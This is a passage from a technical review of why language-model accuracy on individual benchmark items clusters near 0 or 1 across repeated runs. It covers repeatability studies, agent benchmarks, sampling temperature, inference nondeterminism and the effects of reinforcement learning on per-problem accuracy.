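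Llorente de Pedro, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and repeatability of ChatGPT using textual and radiographic data*, gave ChatGPT-5 the notes and X-rays of 30 patients with reversible pulpitis, an inflammation inside the tooth that can still heal, and entered each case 30 times. ChatGPT-5 was right about 97% of the time on four questions about which tooth was affected, the two parts of the diagnosis, and whether the tooth needed a root canal. It was right 4.67% of the time when it had to list the X-ray findings that supported the diagnosis.

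None of the five questions has a bimodal accuracy distribution across patients on its own. On each of the first four, ChatGPT-5 was right in at least 27 of 30 runs for 29 patients and in only seven runs for the remaining one, so the distribution has a single peak near 1 and a strong negative skew. On the X-ray findings, it was never right for 18 patients and was right more than four times for only one, so the distribution peaks at zero and has a positive skew. Together, the five questions give 150 patient-question pairs with a mean accuracy of 78%. Accuracy is at least 0.9 for 116 pairs, at most 0.1 for 27, and in between for only seven. The pooled distribution is bimodal and negatively skewed because it combines four easy questions with one very hard one.

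The high scores in this study are weaker evidence than they seem. Every patient had reversible pulpitis, so a chatbot that gave everyone that diagnosis would have scored 100% on the diagnosis question. Each reply also answered all four questions, and the answers tended to be wrong together. On the exceptional patient, ChatGPT-5 was right in exactly seven of 30 runs on all four questions.

Very easy questions can produce many ceiling items without any polarisation. In *Accuracy and response repeatability of three large language models*, Antony, Harikrishnan and Jayasheelan (2026) asked three chatbots 60 undergraduate multiple-choice questions nine times each and told them to reply with the chosen option only. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.9%, GPT-5.3 98.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97.8%. They were right all nine times on 55, 53 and 55 questions respectively, and no model was wrong all nine times on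 any question.

If every question had the same 98.9% chance of a correct answer, Gemini would be expected to get about 54 of the 60 right every time, which is almost exactly what happened. Its six errors therefore don't suggest that some questions were harder for it than others. The same calculation gives about 52 questions for GPT-5.3, also close to the actual number. For Claude it gives 49, but Claude got 55 right every time because its 12 errors were concentrated on five questions. The estimates of per-question accuracy are negatively skewed for all three models, but none of the distributions has a second peak.

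### Fifty runs with step-by-step reasoning

Zhang and colleagues asked four models to reason step by step before answering and ran each item 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. They used four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions that a program can check) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about long stories). On MMLU-Pro, IFEval and MuSR, per-item accuracies were spread across the range from 0 to 1, and the paper compares the models to random samplers. On GSM8K, the accuracies were more concentrated near 0 and 1.

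The paper shows these distributions as smoothed curves, but its standard errors allow a more exact comparison. With *n* items and *K* runs,

(standard error of the mean)² = (variance between items) ÷ *n* + (variance within items) ÷ (*nK*)

With 50 runs the second term is small, so multiplying the squared standard error by *n* nearly gives the variance between items. Dividing this by mean × (1 − mean) gives the same share that Cacioli reports. After a small correction for the second term, the results are:

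| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 74% (mean 46%) | 83% (63%) | 62% (53%) | 42% (36%) |
| IFEval | 58% (71%) | 67% (80%) | 70% (71%) | 57% (50%) |
| GSM8K | 47% (86%) | 58% (95%) | 62% (90%) | 53% (85%) |
| MuSR | 34% (29%) | 59% (58%) | 26% (51%) | 22% (51%) |

Qwen 2.5 and Ministral on MuSR provide the best examples of a per-item accuracy distribution that is neither bimodal nor skewed. Both score about 51%, and a Beta distribution with that mean and such low variance between items has a single peak in the middle. On a typical MuSR question, these models are right in some runs and wrong in others, and two runs of the same question would disagree almost 40% of the time.

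The MMLU-Pro and IFEval results contradict Cacioli's less than the word "random" suggests. For all four models on both benchmarks, the Beta distribution with the same mean and variance is U-shaped. It has many items in the middle, as Zhang and colleagues observed, but peaks at both ends.

GSM8K looks concentrated partly because the models score so highly on it. Two runs of Llama 3.1 8B would give different results on about 13% of questions, the same as on MMLU-Pro. The other three models are steadier on GSM8K than on MMLU-Pro. For Llama 3.1 8B, the matching Beta distribution puts about 68% of GSM8K questions above 0.9 accuracy and 2% below 0.1, so it is negatively skewed with hardly any second peak.

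The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the steadiest model overall. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 on GSM8K and MuSR, the smaller Llama's per-question accuracies spread further into the middle of the range, while the larger one's changed less.

Some of the Llama runs seem to have had another source of variation. If the 50 runs of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K were independent, their best and worst scores should be about three percentage points apart, but the paper reports a gap of 18.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, the expected gap is about one point and the reported gap is 10. For Qwen and Ministral, the expected and reported gaps agree closely on both benchmarks. At least one Llama run probably went wrong in some other way, but a single faulty run out of 50 can change an item's estimated accuracy by at most 0.02, so it wouldn't change the overall shape of the distribution much.

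### Agents on long tasks

Agents have more chances than question-answering models to succeed in one run and fail in the next. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks, with eight attempts per task. In half the tasks, the agent works from a single assignment. In the other half, a simulated employee supplies information, approves actions and changes instructions along the way. An attempt is a full pass only if it meets every requirement.

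| Model | Single-turn: never / sometimes / always | Full-pass rate | Multi-turn: never / sometimes / always | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6 / 19 / 0 | 38.5% | 6 / 18 / 1 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 / 11 / 6 | 42.0% | 7 / 16 / 2 | 44.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 5 / 19 / 1 | 34.0% | 3 / 22 / 0 | 36.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 / 12 / 8 | 55.0% | 11 / 9 / 5 | 42.5% |

Grok and Sol have similar overall pass rates on the multi-turn tasks, but their passes are distributed very differently across tasks. Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none on every run. Sol passed five tasks on every run and failed 11 on every run.

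Rupawalla also reports how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. If all tasks were equally hard for Grok, this would happen 13.3% of the time, the square of its mean success rate of 36.5%. The actual figure is 16.0%. For Sol, equal difficulty would give 18.1%, but the actual figure is 36.3%. The excess over the square of the mean is the variance in success rate between tasks, which accounts for about 12% of the total variance for Grok and 75% for Sol. Grok's distribution therefore has a single peak in the middle, while Sol's has two peaks, although both models attempted the same tasks.

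Many results are mixed partly because a single missing part fails the whole task. In a task about settling the sale of a truck, Claude Opus divided the money correctly in all eight attempts but met the requirement for reporting the status of the title document in only four. It passed the whole task in two. Results on a task that depends on one decision can be as polarised as those on a multiple-choice question. When the agents had to divide assets among three business partners, Opus and Sol each succeeded in all eight attempts, Grok in one and Gemini in none. Grok and Gemini made exactly the same wrong payments in all 15 of their failures.

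Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SWE*, asked agents to repair software that they could also operate through its screen, and protected tests then checked the result. Three models attempted each task three times. For web applications and games, the paper gives the share of tasks by number of successes:

| Tasks | Model | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web (36) | GPT-6 Astra | 25.0% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 61.1% |
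| Web (36) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Web (36) | Claude Fable 5 | 38.9% | 5.6% | 13.9% | 41.7% |
| Game (29) | GPT-6 Astra | 37.9% | 6.9% | 20.7% | 34.5% |
| Game (29) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0% | 3.4% | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Game (29) | Claude Fable 5 | 58.6% | 13.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |

On the web tasks, all three distributions have two peaks, and GPT-6 Astra's is also negatively skewed. Astra had mixed results on only 14% of these tasks, compared with the roughly 66% expected if every task had the same chance of success. Each model had mixed results on 28% of the game tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's distribution there has a peak at zero but almost no tasks at the top of the accuracy range.

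Three attempts are too few to distinguish an impossible task from a difficult one, since an agent with a 20% chance of success will fail all three about half the time. The tasks also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because several are variants of the same repair in the same application and are likely to succeed or fail together.

### Format, length and difficulty

Because these studies used different numbers of runs, the share of variance between items is a fairer basis for comparison than floor and ceiling counts. The table applies the calculation used for Bank-World to the other studies' counts and adds one of Zhang and colleagues' results:

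| Study and model | Items | Runs | Mean | Between-item share | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli, Qwen 2.5 7B | multiple choice | 10 | 45% | 89% | bimodal, slight positive skew |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | web repairs | 3 | 68% | 79% | bimodal, negative skew |
| Morales Morillo and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 | short open answers, strict marking | 30 | 34% | 78% | bimodal, positive skew |
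| Rupawalla, GPT-6.1 Sol | multi-turn banking | 8 | 43% | 75% | bimodal, slight positive skew |
| Llorente de Pedro and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 | identifying the tooth | 30 | 97% | 66% | one peak, negative skew |
| Zhang and colleagues, Ministral 8B | reasoning about stories | 50 | 51% | 22% | one peak in the middle |
| Rupawalla, Grok 4.7 | multi-turn banking | 8 | 37% | 12% | one peak in the middle |
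| Antony and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | multiple choice | 9 | 99% | 3% | one peak, negative skew in the estimates |

Multiple-choice questions appear at both ends of this table, so the answer format alone doesn't determine the shape. MMLU-Pro gives a better comparison because three of the studies used it. For Llama 3.1 8B, Cacioli obtained a share of about 74%, as did Zhang and colleagues. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Cacioli obtained 89% and Zhang and colleagues 62%, so two runs would disagree on about 5% and 19% of questions respectively. Step-by-step reasoning may explain the difference, but Cacioli's method section doesn't say whether the models reasoned before answering. Other possible explanations are that Cacioli used compressed copies of the models and only four subjects. Reasoning doesn't always produce mixed results, since Xu and Wu used models that reason before they answer and found almost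 none on MMLU-Pro.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K produces steadier results partly because its short solutions leave fewer points where two runs can diverge. The agents' results only partly support this. In Bank-World, differences between tasks accounted for a smaller share of the variance on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn tasks for Gemini, Opus and Grok, but a larger share for Sol. The two sets also contain different tasks, so this isn't a controlled test of length.

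How many items are mixed depends on how hard the test is for the model. In Xu and Wu's screening, harder mathematics tests had more mixed items, and IFBench had more than the easier IFEval. But when tasks are too hard for a model, it fails them on every run, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with most of the game repairs. Mixed items are likely to be most common when many items are close to the limit of what the model can do.

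A histogram of partial credit shows how much of each answer is correct, not how often a model answers correctly across runs. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) scored models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, giving credit for each correct entry. Most models had a large peak at zero and a spread of partial scores, while the strongest reasoning models had peaks at both zero and full credit. Each score comes from a single answer. A score of 0.5 can mean that the model produced half of the list, and another run might produce the same half.

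## How answer sampling produces near-certain right and wrong answers

A language model that answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter computes a score for each letter and converts the scores into probabilities. This conversion alone can turn moderate score differences into answers that are almost always right or almost always wrong.

### From scores to probabilities

The conversion uses a formula called the softmax. If option *i* has the score *y_i* and the temperature is *T*,

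probability of option *i* = exp(*y_i* ÷ *T*) ÷ (sum of exp(*y_j* ÷ *T*) over all options *j*)

With two options, only the gap *d* between them matters, meaning the correct option's score minus the wrong option's score. The probability of a correct answer is then

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*d* ÷ *T*))

If the gap is 0, *p* is 0.5 at every temperature. A gap of 1 gives a *p* of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.81 at 0.7 and 0.993 at 0.2. A gap of −1 gives 0.27, 0.19 and 0.007 at the same temperatures. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the higher-scoring option more likely to be sampled, whether it is right or wrong, but doesn't change which option scores higher.

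Gaps between about −2.2*T* and 2.2*T* give accuracies from 0.1 to 0.9. Every gap outside that range gives an accuracy below 0.1 or above 0.9. If the gaps vary widely compared with the temperature, most items must have these extreme accuracies.

### When one peak becomes two

Suppose that *d* varies across items according to a normal distribution centred on zero, so that the correct option is as likely to trail as to lead. Then *d* ÷ *T* is also normal, and statisticians call the resulting distribution of *p* logit-normal. Frederic and Lad, in *Two Moments of the Logitnormal Distribution*, give the equation for its peaks and troughs. If *d* ÷ *T* has mean *m* and variance *v*, they lie at the values of *x* that satisfy

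log(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)) = *v*(2*x* − 1) + *m*

When *m* is 0, *x* = 0.5 is always a solution. At that point the left side has a slope of 4 and the right side has a slope of 2*v*. If *v* is 2 or less, the two sides meet nowhere else, and the distribution has one peak in the middle. If *v* is above 2, the right side rises faster just above 0.5, but the left side grows without limit as *x* approaches 1, so the two must meet again. By symmetry, they also meet below 0.5. The distribution then has peaks at the two new solutions and a trough at 0.5.

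For gaps with a standard deviation of 1.2, the variance of *d* ÷ *T* is 1.44 ÷ *T*², which exceeds 2 at temperatures below about 0.85:

| Temperature | Variance of *d* ÷ *T* | Peaks | Items below 0.1 | Between 0.1 and 0.9 | Above 0.9 | Share of variance between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.44 | one | 3% | 93% | 3% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | two | 7% | 86% | 7% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 2.94 | two | 10% | 80% | 10% | 34% |
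| 0.2 | 36 | two | 36% | 29% | 36% | 75% |

At a temperature of 0.7, the peaks are at accuracies of about 0.08 and 0.92, but they are only 23% higher than the trough, and most items lie between them. A variance slightly above 2 is enough to produce two peaks but not a polarised benchmark. In Cacioli's experiment, differences between questions accounted for 74% to 96% of the small models' variance at a temperature of 0.7. Reproducing that would take gaps several times as wide as in this example.

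As Frederic and Lad point out, the logit-normal distribution's curve always falls to zero at 0 and 1, whereas a U-shaped Beta curve grows without limit there. With a finite number of runs, the two distributions can be hard to tell apart.

### A positive average gap

A high-scoring model favours the correct option on most items, so its average gap is positive. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is still 1.2, the mean accuracy at a temperature of 0.7 is 72%. Per-item accuracy then has a skewness of −0.95 and a single peak near 0.99, with a tail towards zero. Too few items have large negative gaps to produce a lower peak. At a temperature of 0.2, the same gaps give a mean of 79%, a skewness of about −1.4 and two peaks. Accuracy is then above 0.9 on about 68% of items and below 0.1 on 12%.

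Strong models therefore need a wider spread of gaps to produce two peaks. At a mean accuracy of 80%, the variance of *d* ÷ *T* has to exceed roughly 6, instead of 2. This could explain why some high-scoring models in the previous section had a long tail but no second peak.

The normal distribution of gaps is an assumption, and real gaps could be skewed or clustered. The S-shaped formula also applies beyond the two-option example. Zhang and colleagues show that it matches the simplest version of item response theory, the standard statistical model of exams, in which the probability of success depends on a test taker's ability minus a question's difficulty. A single model's ability is fixed, so normally distributed difficulties produce the same shapes, whatever process generates the answers.

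### How confident models are on exam questions

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) directly measured the probabilities that 18 instruction-tuned models assigned to the answer options in about 1,050 four-option questions from American school tests and Cambridge English exams. For each question, they applied the softmax to the scores of the four answer letters and averaged over four orderings of the options. They compared these probabilities with the share of human test takers who chose each option.

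Most of the models, especially the very large ones, put almost all the probability on one option, while human answers were more spread out. The researchers had to raise the temperature to match the human pattern as closely as possible, and larger models needed higher temperatures. In the score-gap model, this means that larger models have wider gaps, so their accuracy is near 0 or 1 on more items at any given temperature.

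The human figures describe disagreement among many people who each answered once. A single student asked repeatedly might give the same answer every time. The comparison therefore shows that a large model's answers vary less than answers do across a population of students, which doesn't necessarily mean the model is overconfident.

### Repeating questions at different temperatures

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, tested the effect of temperature on actual answers. They asked several models the four-option questions of MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times:

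| Model | Temperature | Consistently right | Consistently wrong | Inconsistent | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.3 | 43% | 10% | 47% | 59.0% |
| | 0.7 | 24% | 2% | 75% | 52.0% |
| | 1.0 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 21% | 64.5% |
| | 0.7 | 49% | 12% | 38% | 63.4% |
| | 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 50% | 61.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 82.6% |
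| | 0.7 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 82.5% |
| | 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 13% | 82.3% |

Raising the temperature moved questions out of both extremes, as the formula predicts. The effect was large for the base model, smaller for the instruction-tuned version, and slight for the 72-billion-parameter model. A given temperature change has less effect when the gaps are wide, which also fits the contrast between Zhang and colleagues' two Llama models. The table may understate the number of questions with zero accuracy, because a question that a model always gets wrong counts as inconsistent if the model picks different wrong letters.

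Consistent answers were also more often correct at high temperatures. Of the base model's consistent answers, 81% were right at a temperature of 0.3 and 94% at 1.0. At a high temperature, only questions with large gaps still get consistent answers, and when the average gap is positive, larger gaps are more likely to be positive. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, some weak models' consistent answers were less often correct at high temperatures. For BioMistral 7B, the share that were right fell from 34% to 20%, which would make sense if its gaps were usually negative.

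The example with a standard deviation of 1.2 also helps explain why variation shifted from questions to runs in Wang's CRUXEval comparison as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 0.8. In the example, the total variance is the same at both temperatures because the mean stays at 50%, but differences between items account for 75% of it at 0.2 and 29% at 0.8. Wang measured differences between pairs of models, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

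### What happens at temperature zero

As the temperature approaches zero, *d* ÷ *T* goes to infinity for any positive gap and to negative infinity for any negative one, so every item should be either always right or always wrong. With an average gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, 80% of items would have an accuracy of exactly 1 and the other 20% exactly 0.

Hosted models don't reach this limit because their scores change slightly from one request to the next. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

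Rounding alone would produce the same error every time. When the Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got identical results. The scores vary because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Batch size changes from moment to moment with the number of other users, so two identical requests can receive slightly different scores.

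These differences matter only when two options are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*) had a small Qwen model make 32,640 next-token predictions on fixed texts, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top choice changed in 62 cases (0.19%), all among the 1,405 predictions in which the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running each text alone again changed nothing.

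Numerical precision had a large effect. In a separate comparison on one processor, batching changed 320 predictions in one common 16-bit number format, 45 in another, and none in a 32-bit format. Input length also mattered. In the first format, batching altered the gap between the top two scores in more than half of predictions for 256-token texts but in none for 512-token texts, so an evaluator who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable.

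A change in 0.19% of predictions would rarely affect a one-letter answer, but if the changes were independent, a reply of 300 pieces would have a 43% chance of containing at least one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran a prompt in a batch of eight, and the reply matched the original for 57 pieces and differed at the 58th. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the text of 53.8% of replies to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They reduced this to 38.1% by training the model to avoid near-ties, but its accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

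Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the effect on correct answers. They asked five models the questions of eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each at temperature zero, with a fixed random seed. For each task, they report the share of questions answered correctly at least once and the share answered correctly every time, which together give the shares below:

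| Model and task | Never right | Sometimes right | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 61% | 5% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B, college mathematics | 15% | 63% | 22% |

These are the results when the prompt included a few solved examples. On college mathematics, GPT-4o and Llama are far from the all-or-nothing limit, while GPT-3.5 is close to it. Reply length is a likely reason, because longer replies went with less agreement across the study. GPT-3.5 produced exactly the same text in all ten runs for 76% of the questions, while GPT-4o did so for none. Some of the variation may come from the hand-written rules used to extract the answers. When Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama 3 on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations, its results were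 identical every time.

### How reasoning mixes different paths

When a model reasons step by step, the scores for the final answer depend on what it has already written. Each run can follow a different path, so an item's accuracy is an average over paths:

*p* = sum over paths of (probability of the path) × (probability of a correct answer after that path)

Suppose 60% of runs set up a problem correctly and then give the right answer 99% of the time, while the other 40% make an early mistake and then give the right answer only 2% of the time. The item's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60. The model puts almost all of its probability on one final answer in every run, yet the item lies in the middle of the accuracy distribution. An evaluator who looked only at the answer scores at the end of one run would wrongly classify the item as nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

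Reasoning can also have the opposite effect. If most paths lead to the same answer, or if the model corrects early mistakes, the average stays close to 0 or 1. That could be why Xu and Wu found so few mixed results on MMLU-Pro.

Temperature affects every step of the reasoning, so its effect on the final answer no longer follows the two-option formula. At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely next piece each time, but the resulting path may not lead to the answer that most sampled paths reach. In the example above, that path could include the early mistake, which would reduce the item's accuracy from 0.60 to almost 0. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, sampling raised some scores and lowered others. On the long stories of MuSR, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% at temperature zero and 29.0% with sampling. On MMLU-Pro, Ministral 8B scored 39.7% at temperature zero and 36.3% with sampling.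 Wang also found that total variation was predictable except for step-by-step reasoning at low temperature.

Rounding differences also matter more when models reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a 16-bit format, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, about the same as the share of heads in 30 independent coin tosses. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers. Models not trained for reasoning generally varied less.

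### How errors multiply in long tasks

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *q*, and one error ruins the result, then

*p* = *q*^*n*

With a 99% success rate per step, *p* is 0.90 for 10 steps, 0.61 for 50 and 0.37 for 100. For tasks of 11 to 229 steps, *p* lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A benchmark of tasks in that range would have most of its items in the middle, even though the model rarely fails at any single step. If the benchmark also included many tasks that were far shorter and many that were far longer, it could have peaks at both ends.

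Steps usually differ in difficulty, and one very hard step is enough to create a floor item. If nine steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and a tenth succeeds only 2% of the time, the task succeeds about 2% of the time. A ceiling item requires every step to be reliable, so longer tasks are less likely to be ceiling items. The identical wrong payments that Grok and Gemini kept making in Bank-World seem to come from a hard step of this kind.

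An agent that can correct its errors can handle longer tasks. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step corrects nine out of ten errors, that rate rises to 99.9%, and the task lengths that give mixed results shift from 11–229 steps to 106–2,301 steps.

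## How reinforcement learning moves questions towards the extremes

Training produces the score gaps that make an answer nearly certain. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers, often abbreviated as RLVR, acts directly on per-item accuracy. The model attempts problems that a program can mark, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make correct answers more likely. Average accuracy rises, but not evenly. Many problems that the model used to solve sometimes reach an accuracy near 1. Problems that it almost never solved tend to stay where they were, and in some experiments more of them drop to zero.

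### One training step

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a checker marks each one 1 or 0. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the software then compares each mark with the rest of the group:

advantage = (mark − group mean) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's marks)

Reinforcement learning makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and advantages further from zero have larger effects. Each training step combines many problems. For example, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 128 problems per step, with eight answers to each.

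If one answer in eight is correct, the group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. With four correct answers, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every mark equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the update.

A problem therefore contributes only when its group is mixed, which for eight answers happens with probability

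1 − *p*^8 − (1 − *p*)^8

| Accuracy on the problem | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.02 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.98 | 15% |

In the two-option model from the previous section, a group with a share *q* of correct answers widens the gap between the right and wrong options in proportion to √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Averaged over all possible groups of eight, this effect is about nine times as strong for a problem with an accuracy of 0.5 as for one with an accuracy of 0.02. Accuracy therefore rises quickly on problems in the middle, slowing only when it is close to 1, and barely changes on the hardest ones.

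The average push is positive even for the hardest problems, so if a model could learn each problem separately, none would be expected to get worse. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) explains that a rare success can become rarer because all problems share the same parameters, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. When a batch contains one very hard problem and several easier ones, all eight sampled answers to the hard problem are usually wrong, and the easier problems alone determine the update.

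Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for such interference during training. They collected correct solutions from the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and found that the model became less likely to write them as training continued. This alone doesn't show that accuracy fell, because the model could have shifted towards other correct solutions. However, across pairs of training checkpoints, larger falls in likelihood went with larger falls in the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

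### Histograms before and after training

Yue and colleagues compared the distribution of per-item accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. For each problem in Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, they sampled 128 answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. After training, fewer problems had low accuracies such as 0.1 or 0.2 and more had accuracies near 1, but more also had an accuracy of 0.

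Another of their experiments puts numbers on the change. They trained the same base model on 2,000 of the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500. The "never solved" columns give the share of problems with no correct answer in 256 attempts:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, held out: mean | Never solved | MATH-500: mean | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 30.9% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
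| 150 | 25.1% | 31.7% | 74.4% | 2.8% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 33.4% | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 36.1% | 76.3% | 4.6% |

In the first 150 steps, mean accuracy on the held-out olympiad problems rose by 14.9 percentage points, and only about seven more problems became unsolved. In the next 300 steps, the mean rose by only 3.2 points, and about 36 more problems became unsolved. On MATH-500, which is much easier, the number of never-solved problems was only four higher at the end than at the start.

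A Beta distribution fitted to the mean and the never-solved share roughly describes the rest of the accuracy distribution. For the held-out olympiad problems, the share of variance between items rises from about 30% before training to 70% after 450 steps. For MATH-500, it rises from 37% to 73%, and the fitted curve changes from a single peak at 0 to two peaks, with the larger one at 1, making it both bimodal and negatively skewed. Two numbers are just enough to fit the curve, so they can't be used to test whether a Beta distribution is the right shape.

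In the fitted curves, the number of runs per problem can determine whether the share of floor items rises or falls after training. On the olympiad problems, the expected share with no correct answer in 256 runs rises from 31% to 36%. With ten runs, it falls from 64% to 54%, because training lifts many problems out of the range from 0.01 to 0.2, where ten failures in a row are common. The change switches from a fall to a rise at roughly 65 runs. An evaluator who ran each problem ten times would therefore miss the growth at zero.

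Some of the problems that Yue and colleagues counted as solvable before training were no longer solvable afterwards. The base model solved 23 of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the base model had solved, and solved one that the base model had not. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not restore the lost coverage, so the effect of training isn't just that of sampling at a lower temperature.

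### Following individual questions

Kim and colleagues sampled 256 answers to every MATH-500 question from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, before and after training it on 7,500 similar problems. They could then see how accuracy changed on each question, which histograms don't show.

The base model answered 78 questions correctly 65 to 128 times each. After training, 65 of these questions rose above 128 correct answers, 12 stayed in the same range and one fell. Questions with one to four correct answers before training moved much less. Of these, 61.1% stayed in that range, 16.7% fell to zero and 22.2% rose.

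Chance alone could produce about as many falls to zero as Kim and colleagues found, though they interpret these falls as a sign that training sacrifices the hardest questions. Even if the model hasn't changed, a question with a true accuracy of 1 in 128 has a 13% probability of getting no correct answers in a second set of 256. For a true accuracy of 1 in 256, the probability is 37%. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that the hardest questions improve far less than easier ones. On the training problems, average accuracy rose by 36.6 percentage points for those with 65 to 128 correct answers before training, but by only 0.6 points for those with one to four.

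### What happens when training continues too long

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The share of problems the model answered correctly in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. By the later passes, the model was therefore training mostly on problems it already solved reliably.

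The extra practice helped little on new problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, and their explanation applies when the developer wants to increase the number of problems the model can solve given many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts on average is virtually certain to solve it at least once in 256. Raising its accuracy on that problem can't increase the number it can solve, but the update can make it less likely to solve others. Only problems with no correct answers in the group can add much to that number.

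Chen and colleagues tested this by training a copy of the model only on those problems. They scored correct answers +1 and wrong answers −1 without comparing them with the group average, so a group of eight wrong answers made those answers less likely. Under GRPO, such a group would have no effect. On the harder benchmarks, the resulting model solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts than the base model. Training only on problems that the model already solved more often tended to reduce that number.

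A less extreme version of their method gives most of the weight to all-wrong groups and some to groups with few correct answers. The table compares it with standard training:

| Benchmark | Model | Mean accuracy | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | base | 64.5% | 96.2% |
| | GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% |
| | reweighted training | 75.6% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | base | 7.4% | 53.3% |
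| | GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| | reweighted training | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The reweighted method gives up a little average accuracy but avoids the loss of solvable problems. Its gain on AIME 2025 is only three problems out of 30. On OlympiadBench and Minerva, it kept the number of solvable problems about level with the base model. Stopping training after five passes also recovered part of the loss. The increase in problems with zero accuracy therefore depends on which problems the developer trains on and for how long, and is avoidable even when training rewards correct answers.

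### The dispute over sharpening and expansion

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues argue for the second view, often called sharpening, because the base model can usually solve the same problems given enough attempts.

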